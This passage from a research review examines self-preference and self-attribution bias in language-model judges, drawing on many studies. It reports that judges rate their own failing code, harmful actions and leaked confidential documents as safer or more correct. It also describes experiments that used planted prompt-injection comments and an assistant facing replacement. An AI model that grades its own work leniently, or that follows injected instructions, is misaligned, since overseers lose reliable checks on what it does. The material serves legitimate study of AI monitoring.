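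The subject of the criterion seemed to matter more. Criteria about referring people to emergency care multiplied the same odds by 2.2 (95% interval 1.2 to 3.9). The estimate for communication criteria was 6.5, but the interval ran from 1.1 to 38, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The regression found no clear self-preference across the twelve judges because some favoured themselves, others did the opposite, and these biases cancelled out.

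### Capable judges are not reliably fairer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang and colleagues tested whether better judges show less self-preference, as they should if it comes only from poor judgment. They used 20 models and 100 everyday requests, mostly for writing, information and explanations, with the equal-quality pairs and baseline described earlier.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no preference either way. Each judge also compared 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points out of 10. Thirteen judges picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 percentage points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between. The table shows five of the thirteen, with differences calculated from unrounded rates.

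| Judge | Clear pairs judged correctly | Picked own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best of the 20 models at spotting the clearly better answer and also the most biased towards itself. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either. The two DeepSeek models come from the same product line but differ by 20 points, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

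Some of the other estimates mean little. GLM-4.5-Air, for example, appears to favour itself by 9.5 points, but it picked the clearly better answer only 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

The apparent direction of a bias also depends on the two models that decided which answers were equal. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overrate Claude's answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 will seem too harsh on its own answers even if it judges perfectly. Yang and colleagues checked the pairs with three human experts, who sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality. The experts and the automatic method agreed on 79.8% of pairs. That is fairly good for answers chosen to have nearly equal scores, but errors could still affect one generator more than another.

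### Four earlier designs with a control added

The harmful propensity can't separate self-preference from guessing, so Roytburg and colleagues reran four designs with the control described earlier, which measures how much more often a judge votes for its own losing answer than for another model's. The designs were the tests by Chen and colleagues, a 2024 experiment on news summaries by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, a 2025 test of reading comprehension by Mahbub and Feng, and the panel-labelled comparisons from *Beyond the Surface*.

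The reruns produced 54 results, each for one judge on one task. The excess was statistically significant in 28. In 21 it was zero or negative, meaning the judge was no more likely to vote for its own losing answer. In the other 5 it was positive but could have been due to chance.

| Task | Results | Significant excess | Zero or negative | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 11 | 2 | 7 | 20.0 points |
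| Knowledge | 11 | 7 | 2 | 23.3 points |
| Code | 11 | 7 | 3 | 10.3 points |
| General instructions | 8 | 5 | 3 | 22.9 points |
| Translation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8.1 points |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12.3 points |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 points |
| News summaries | 4 | 0 | 4 | none |

With 54 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results, so the 28 found are strong evidence that some self-preference is real. The evidence for reversals is weaker, because the significance test detects only favouritism and the largest negative results come from the news summaries, where the labels may have caused them (see the previous section).

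The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, it is the share of self-preference covered by the results that stayed significant, while in the introduction it is the share explained by the judges' uncertainty. The detailed results support the introduction. They list how far each judge's rate fell when the researchers applied the control, and these falls average 89.6% if the news summaries are left out. The control therefore removes 89.6% and leaves 10.4%, which matches the description in the paper's conclusion.

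That average somewhat overstates the typical fall, because a negative excess for a judge counts as a fall of more than 100%. Capping each fall at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Among the 28 results that stayed significant, the average fall was 75%, so even in those results most of the original figure was not self-preference.

The control removes most of Llama-3.1-8B's apparent bias on the translation task. The model voted for its own losing translations 42.4% of the time and for other models' losing translations about 39% of the time. The excess is only 3 points, so the model was mostly just a poor judge of translations. Roytburg and colleagues also found that judges were about as uncertain when voting on their own losing answers as on other models', with a correlation of 0.85 between the two.

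The remaining self-preference is concentrated in larger models. On knowledge questions, the excess in the Qwen2.5 family rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess, 23.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B was 12.6 points less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for others'. These results partly support the finding that stronger models favour their own wrong answers more, but the effect is much smaller than in the raw rates. The evidence is weakest for maths, where Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess is based on only 20 losing answers.

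This remaining excess may still come from something other than a preference for the judge's own authorship. Suppose a judge wrongly rates B as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Its own answer will usually be B, while another model's wrong answer may be C. The judge will then favour its own answer because that answer is B, regardless of which model wrote it. This shared error could help explain why more of the effect survives on knowledge questions than in maths. It probably isn't the full explanation, since the overall results were similar when both losing answers made the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the models may instead have learned to find certain styles of argument persuasive.

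Their criticism applies less to the other two studies, which already compare how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers. In the work of Pombal and colleagues, the closest match to their control is a set of HealthBench criteria that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 1.44 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison covered more than 8,000 criteria, and both confidence intervals were well above 1.

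The control also weakens the case for reasoning as a remedy. When Roytburg and colleagues let judges reason before voting on maths answers, the excess rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B, but fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from −4.7 to −7.3. The size of the Qwen increases is uncertain because the figures without reasoning rest on fewer than 30 losing answers each. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern on IFEval. With reasoning set to high, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its overestimation ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. Reasoning seems to help judges find mistakes in general, but it may help them less with their own.

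How a model treats its own work varies by task, so a single number can't summarise it. With the control in place, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on knowledge questions and disfavoured them by 4 points in maths. On the everyday requests that Yang and colleagues used, it preferred other models' answers by 15 points.

### From failed criteria to harmful text

Most of these experiments ask which of two answers is better, which is not the question a safety judge faces. A judge might prefer its own harmful answer to another model's and still mark both as unsafe. The false passes measured by Pombal and colleagues are a closer match, because the judge reads one text and decides whether it meets one standard. These are some of the HealthBench results:

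| Judge | False passes, own answers | False passes, unrelated models' answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.2% | 12.5% | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 |

GPT-5 has the highest ratio of the twelve judges, but of the four judges in the table, it wrongly passed the smallest share of its own failures. Llama 4 Scout was stricter with itself than with others but still passed a quarter of its own failures. If harm judgments follow the same pattern, a developer choosing a safety judge should look at the overall miss rate first, because differences in general leniency are much larger than those due to self-preference.

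It isn't clear that judgments of harmful text follow the same pattern as judgments of code. A judge that passes failing code usually can't tell that the code will fail, but one that passes a harmful text may fully understand it and apply a looser standard than the policy requires. Models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and there is no equivalent training for faulty programs. Refusal training could make a judge stricter with harmful text from any source, or it could leave the shared errors described earlier in place.

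HealthBench comes closest to testing how models judge harmful content because it includes bad medical advice, but a panel of models produced its labels, and many of its criteria are about completeness or tone. None of the four studies used text that a model had written in a cipher, and none told the judge that it had written the text it was grading.

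## Experiments on what causes self-preference

A judge that isn't told who wrote an answer can favour its own work only because of something in the text. It may recognise its own writing, prefer familiar wording without identifying the author, or accept a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake. When the judge is told who wrote the answer, the label alone may change its verdict. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the model, the wording or the label, and the experiments suggest that more than one is partly right.

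### Recognising their own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise the same articles. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another author, both unlabelled, and was asked separately which was better and which it had written. The probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both presentation orders, was its self-preference score on the first question and its self-recognition score on the second. Self-recognition here means only picking out one's own text more often than chance, which doesn't require a sense of self.

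GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from people's but not from the other models'. Recognition was much weaker when a model judged one summary at a time, as a safety judge usually does. When asked whether it had written a particular summary, GPT-4 gave "yes" an average probability of about 4% for its own summaries and 20% for Llama 2's.

The models' preference for their own summaries was larger than the differences in quality that people saw. In a human evaluation that Panickssery and colleagues added to the conference version of the paper, raters chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by considerably more.

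The researchers then changed how well the models recognised their own summaries by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Each example contained two summaries and identified the one the model had written. With 500 training articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both reached over 90% accuracy on new articles. Other training runs had smaller effects or lowered recognition. Across all these versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, even when a model was trained on one news collection and tested on the other.

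This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between different models. GPT-4 might recognise itself well and prefer its own summaries because it is more capable, whereas fine-tuning changes recognition within a single model. Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the training had improved the models' writing, which would have justified a higher self-preference, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. As a further control, the researchers trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The self-preference of these versions was about what their recognition scores would predict.

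The experiment does not prove the cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Both scores are averages of probabilities, and fine-tuning made the models more confident, so a model that leans slightly towards its own summary on both questions could score higher on both just by becoming more confident. The recognition training also trained models to answer "1" or "2" according to which summary was their own. The quality question used the same answer format, so the habit may have carried over. The unrelated tasks wouldn't reveal this because they didn't train models to pick their own summaries. The main experiment also had no reference label for the better summary in each pair. The rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, described earlier, found no excess self-preference on news summaries, but its labels may be biased.

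A more direct test is to disguise the model's text without changing the model. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on reading-comprehension questions, where each answer consisted of a multiple-choice option and an explanation. When a judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right, the correlation between identifying the wrong answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63. Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct competing answer more often. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and people rated the edited and original versions as equally good.

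Small changes in wording affect self-preference. But swapping words makes a text both harder for the model to recognise as its own and less like what it would have written, so the result is equally consistent with self-recognition and with a preference for familiar wording.

### Familiar wording

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to each token based on the ones before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

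perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generated the text by choosing tokens it gave high probabilities.

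In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argued that the bias is essentially a preference for familiar text rather than for the judge's own text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Eight models judged the pairs that included their own answers. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

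To test the explanation, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often people and judges chose the first answer at each level. Four of the six judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Those four favoured another model's low-perplexity answers about as strongly as their own. This is consistent with the judges responding to familiar wording rather than authorship.

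This evidence has some gaps. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they couldn't test their explanation on the model with the largest bias. They tested newer Llama models, which also favoured low-perplexity text, but had no human votes on those models' own answers. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favoured low-perplexity text and gave its own text lower perplexity than other models' text. The study is also observational, so judges may have favoured low-perplexity text for its other qualities.

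Familiarity doesn't explain every bias of this kind either. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between a correct answer in Chinese and a wrong one in English. Differences in perplexity correlated only weakly with its choices (about −0.3 to −0.4 across the study's settings), and its bias towards English remained when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Pombal and colleagues tested perplexity and recognition on the same data. For each of nine judges, they divided all twelve models' outputs into four equal groups by how predictable the judge found them, then recalculated the overestimation ratio within each group. If predictability explained the whole bias, the ratio would be 1. Only the most predictable group contained enough of the judges' own outputs to be informative. In that group, the ratio was 0.94 for writing instructions, 1.03 for medical chats and 1.48 for code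 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). So predictability can't easily explain the self-preference on code, though it might explain most of it on the other two benchmarks. The matching is loose, because a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable even within that group.

They then asked each judge whether it had written each output. The next table covers only outputs the judge really had written, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

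| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge claimed the output | Ratio when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (writing instructions) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |
| HealthBench (medical chats) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |

On code, the judges were lenient towards failing programs they claimed to have written and strict with the rest. That supports the recognition explanation, but a judge may also claim a program because it looks correct, and grade it leniently for the same reason. The analysis could separate these explanations by including other models' failing programs that a judge wrongly claims. If believing that it wrote a program makes a judge lenient, it should be lenient with those too.

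### Labels that state the author

Panickssery and colleagues told the judge which model wrote each news summary, so it didn't have to recognise its own text, and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison in their story-ingredient experiment, described earlier, by having models choose from ready-made sentences, so no selection contained a model's own wording. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple program, which compared each selection with the most similar ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Even so, the eight judges in the controlled analysis showed practically no overall preference for their own selections when they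 didn't know which model had made them.

Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. The evidence is fairly weak because Wataoka and colleagues were concerned with familiar wording, and all the selections used the same sentences. The result also fits the recognition explanation if the patterns in each model's choices were too faint for the judges to detect.

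In a second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's selections with selections by other models that it had scored almost equally. They formed 40 pairs per judge. The judge then scored each selection separately, once with a label describing it as "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model". Half of the labels were false. These are the average scores out of 7:

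| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its average score by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. The effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how well the ingredients depended on one another. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with no label, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both, though less under the "own" label.

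Because each selection appeared under both labels, neither its quality nor its familiarity can explain the gap. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous. The judges may associate language models' ideas with being original but impractical, although the experiment didn't test this.

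These results show that stated authorship can cause a bias, but they don't show that it causes the self-preference in ordinary benchmarks, which usually hide the authors' names. They matter more for systems that ask a model to review "your previous answer", because that wording labels the answer as the model's own.

### Shared errors and shared standards

A judge could also pass its own wrong answers without favouring them. A commenter called jimrandomh described how in April 2024, under a forum post about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The argument has four steps:

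1. To check an answer, a judge works out what it thinks the answer should be and compares the two.
2. A model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong in the same way when it tries again.
3. A different model that gets the question wrong will more often make a different mistake.
4. The judge will therefore pass more of its own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers, whether or not it prefers its own work.

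Suppose a judge repeats its original mistake 80% of the time, and another model's wrong answer matches the judge's new answer 30% of the time. If the judge passes every answer that matches its new answer and fails the rest, it will pass 80% of its own wrong answers and 30% of the other model's, a gap of 50 percentage points without any favouritism.

There is good evidence that similar models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, particularly those from the judge's own company, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The result shows how large the effect can be when a judge grades only by comparing answers, though a real judge might also notice a flaw in the reasoning. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines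 AI Oversight* (2025) examined real verdicts and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more similar to theirs, even after controlling for accuracy.

The third step holds only partly, because an independent judge avoids some of the generator's mistakes but far from all of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

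Mahbub and Feng found signs of shared error when they disguised the answers more heavily. They had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have removed any stylistic reason for the judge to prefer its own answer, but self-preference increased. Self-recognition also increased, even though the judge had written the wording of both answers. With no difference in style to go by, the judges seem to have picked the answer they agreed with. This also weakens the case for recognition as a cause, because a judge may label an answer as its own only because it matches what the judge would have answered.

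Mahbub and Feng also tested whether judges favour their own style over their own beliefs. They paired the judge's chosen option with an explanation written by a rival, and the rival's option with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger judges chose the rival's correct option more often when it came with their own explanation, while the weaker judges stuck to their original mistakes more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models favour their own style even over their own beliefs. But stronger models may write more convincing explanations, which could produce both results.

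A similar argument applies to harmful text, with standards in place of beliefs:

1. A model usually answers a borderline request because its training leads it to treat the request as acceptable.
2. As a judge, it applies much the same standard to the answer.
3. Its own harmful answers have therefore already passed the standard that it uses to judge them, while other models' harmful answers passed different standards.
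4. It will miss more of its own harmful answers, even if it treats every author alike.

This argument is weaker than the one about factual mistakes. A model may write something harmful because a user disguised the request, then recognize the harm when it reads the answer without the request. A judge may also have a written policy that is stricter than the standard it follows when answering users. And in *Self-Attribution Bias*, judges with no indication of who wrote an output were barely more lenient towards their own outputs than towards other models'. If shared standards had a large effect, the difference should have been larger.

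Several controls can separate shared error from favouritism:

| Control | What favouritism predicts | What shared error or standards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the judge's wrong answer with another model's identical wrong answer | The judge prefers its own | The judge treats both alike |
| Keep the text and change the stated author | The verdict changes | The verdict stays the same |
| Give the judge the correct answer | It remains more lenient towards its own mistakes | The difference largely disappears |
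| Use only requests that the judge would itself have answered | It misses more of its own harmful answers | It misses everyone's harmful answers at similar rates |

The first control is a stricter form of the replacement test by Roytburg and colleagues, whose results suggest that shared error isn't the full explanation. The third control is less decisive, because favouritism might only affect a judge's verdict when the judge is unsure. The last control requires the judge to respond to each request in a fresh context before grading. None of the experiments in this section used this last control on harmful text.

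### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

Shared error also implies that a model that overlooks a mistake in its own text should overlook the same mistake elsewhere. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it. In the second case, the model continued the reply from there. For example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when the claim was in its own reply.

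Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (correct final answers after an error in the model's reply ÷ correct final answers after the same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. Shared error can't be the reason for this blind spot, because the models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they
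left in what appeared to be their own text.

The results were different for mistakes that models made naturally. When Tsui put mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own answers into the user's message, the same models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Missing knowledge can't explain why the models had left at least that share uncorrected. But they missed roughly nine in ten of these mistakes in both places, as shared error predicts. The 64.5% figure is much higher because the inserted errors included many that the models could easily recognise.

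The blind spot may come from training data rather than favouritism. Tsui found that ordinary training examples rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake, so models may not learn to do it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. A judge is explicitly told to look for mistakes, which may prompt the same checking, so the blind spot could be much smaller in grading than in Tsui's test.

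The experiment also can't show whether authorship itself matters, because moving an error from the user's message to the model's reply changes both its apparent author and its place in the conversation. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to the role in which the text appears.

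## Experiments in which models rate the risk of their own actions

Tsui measured whether models corrected errors they hadn't been asked to look for. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models for explicit ratings, including of harm, and compared how a model rated the same action in different parts of a conversation. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), used a simpler version of the design.

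Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. For each action, the researchers calculate a difference:

shift = rating when the action is in the judge's own turn − rating of the same action in a fresh context

An upward shift in a correctness rating or a downward shift in a risk rating is lenient. The action is identical whether the judge sees it in a fresh context or as its own, so its quality and style can't explain the shift. A judge could show no self-preference in a fresh context and still have a large self-attribution bias.

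### The same patch in three formats

Suppose a model has repaired a website's search page with a patch that copies whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. An attacker could use the search box to read or delete the data. A developer who wants the model to rate this patch could ask in three ways:

| Format | Where the patch is | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, in a new conversation | "Here is a proposed patch. Rate its security risk." |
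| Previous turn | In the model's earlier reply | "Now rate the security risk of the patch above." |
| Same turn | In the reply that the model is still writing | "Write a patch, then rate its security risk." |

In the last two formats, the model can infer that it wrote the patch, because text on its side of a conversation is normally its own. These formats are practical for developers. A follow-up question is simple to add, and it takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

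Khullar and colleagues separately varied who had actually produced the action. In the on-policy tests, the judge rated its own work. In the off-policy tests, it rated work from another source that the researchers had prefilled, meaning they inserted it into the judge's side of the conversation as if the judge had written it.

The code experiments used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. To measure judgments of correctness, the researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. To obtain insecure patches, they planted comments in the code that looked like notes from its maintainers and asked for something unsafe. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads during a task. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instruction.

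Two other settings involved computer use. One had 200 written scenarios, half about phishing or scam emails and the rest about topics such as malware pop-ups and ordinary system notifications. In the other, an AI assistant that handled a company's email and faced replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the newest included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper reports ten models but lists eleven.

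### How far the ratings move

The workshop paper tested models on 65 high-risk phishing and scam scenarios. In a fresh context, the models gave actions such as clicking a phishing link an average risk of 82 out of 100. When the action was in the model's previous turn, the average fell to 61. The exact fall was 20.4 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 22.4), compared with 15.6 points in the same-turn format. A fall of 20.4 points from 82 is about 25%, although the abstract describes it as 20% less risky.

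Some of this fall may be due to timing rather than authorship. In the fresh-context format, the model rated an action it might take, while in the other two it rated an action it had apparently already taken. If someone has clicked a link and nothing bad has visibly happened, a lower estimate of the risk may be reasonable. Adding a condition in which another agent has already clicked the link could separate the two effects.

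Timing is less of a problem with code, because the patch already exists in the fresh context too. In one of the code settings, Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution made a judge five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Like the overestimation ratios described earlier, this figure depends on how rarely the judge approved insecure patches without self-attribution. The error still matters, because approval would let the insecure code into a project.

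In the email setting, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Such reversals towards leniency were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals towards strictness. Random variation could explain part of that imbalance, since an action that scores 9 in a fresh context has much more room to fall than to rise. Rating every action twice in a fresh context would show how much of the imbalance is due to random variation.

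The computer-use results also leave out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or replaced the action with a safer one. The model may have recognised the harm most clearly in those cases, so leaving them out could make the average shift look larger.

The evidence on written text is harder to interpret. For essays on ethical dilemmas, the workshop paper's summary table shows that the previous-turn format made harm ratings more lenient in 57% of cases and stricter in 15%, but its main text puts the lenient share at about a third. Both papers also rank ten models by their average shift on the essays and label seven as stricter towards themselves, which is hard to reconcile with mostly lenient shifts. The most likely explanation is a reversed sign, with negative numbers meaning lower harm scores and therefore more leniency. If so, Gemma 3 27B moved furthest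 towards leniency, by 2.4 points out of 10, and Claude 3.5 Haiku became stricter by 0.7.

### Telling good patches from bad ones

If a judge added one point to every rating, a developer could correct for it by raising the approval threshold by one point. The bias does more damage if it raises the ratings of bad patches more than those of good ones. Khullar and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve":

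AUROC = probability that a random working patch gets a higher correctness rating than a random failing patch, counting ties as half

A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a judge rates three failing patches 2, 4 and 7, and two working patches 6 and 9. If each working patch is paired with each failing one, the working patch has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If self-attribution raises the 4 to an 8, the working patch has the higher rating in only four pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.67. No threshold can correct this, because the judge now rates two failing patches above a working one.

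When the judge rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the judge therefore misranked about 1 in a fresh context, 8 in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since a patch already rated 9 out of 10 can hardly gain, but the judge still became worse at telling the two apart.

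The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in both the on-policy and off-policy tests. According to the caption of the matching plot, GPT-5 wrote all the patches and rated them in the on-policy test, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them in the off-policy test. The caption is more detailed, so the 0.89 and 0.92 are probably for GPT-5. Either way, the fall from 0.99 comes from comparing one judge's ratings of its own patches in different formats.

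### Why a test on fixed examples can mislead

In the off-policy test, the AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats. But if the caption is right, that test also used a different judge, so the two sets of figures don't show how a single judge treats its own code compared with other models' code.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which the models rated one another's work. Khullar and colleagues calculated the average shift for each pairing of judge and generator and found that the largest shifts were concentrated where the two were the same model. The extra effect of a judge's own work is another difference of differences:

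on-policy excess = average shift for the judge's own actions − average shift for other models' actions

If the fresh-context prompt only made judges harsher, the shift would be about the same for a judge's own actions as for others' actions, and the excess would be close to zero. The excess therefore suggests that the judge responds to something about its own work as well as to the format.

Testing a self-checking system on fixed examples can therefore understate how often it approves bad work. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 failing patches written by other models, places each one in the judge's previous turn, and approves any patch that scores 7 or more. The judge approves 30, a miss rate of 3%. In use, the judge rates its own patches, and the same format now adds 2 points to the scores of failing ones. If another 100 in every 1,000 would otherwise have scored 5 or 6, these also pass,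 and the miss rate rises to 13%. The developer would need to test the judge on its own newly written patches to discover this.

Tests on fixed examples can detect some of the bias, though they may underestimate it. In the phishing scenarios, the average risk rating fell by 20 points even though none of the models had produced the actions. Khullar and colleagues also found off-policy shifts for some models on insecure code and on stories about ethical dilemmas.

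One reason for the difference may be that models can sometimes tell that prefilled text isn't theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to make simple choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's turn. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the researchers had put it, and never labelled its own text as inserted. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong.

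When the inserted turns described seriously harmful actions, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned them 88% of the time. The researchers had no examples of the model taking such actions itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. Their coding results suggest that this could happen, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

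Where an action appears in the conversation seems to affect its risk rating more than a statement about who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues showed judges an insecure patch in a fresh context and told them that they had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about its origin. Each model's average ratings under these prompts typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings fell much more when a patch the judge had written appeared in the judge's own turn.

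This seems to conflict with the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, described earlier, in which judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. A third test, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety testing, helps with the comparison. Claude models scored how safely an AI agent had behaved in a set of transcripts, some of which showed it doing something unacceptable, such as expanding its own permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another leading model, but a smaller model that wasn't among the judges had produced them all.

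The studies used different scales, so the next table divides each shift by the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

| Study | Material | Effect of naming the author | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Story ingredients | 0.43 points on a scale of 1 to 7 | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10 | 2% |
| *Self-Attribution Bias* | Insecure code | Typically within 0.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10 | Up to about 5% |
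| Anthropic | Agent transcripts, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale | About 2% or less |

The results conflict little on this common scale. Khullar and colleagues treat half a point as a small difference, but it is larger than the effect that Chae and colleagues confirmed for research proposals and not much smaller than the one for story ingredients. The shift in the phishing scenarios, where the position of the action implied its author, was 20% of the scale. The comparison is rough because judges rarely use a whole scale, and because some of these ratings concern taste and others security.

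The effect of a label also depends on which model is judging. Anthropic found clear favouritism in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, especially when the prompt included a reminder that the model was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test.

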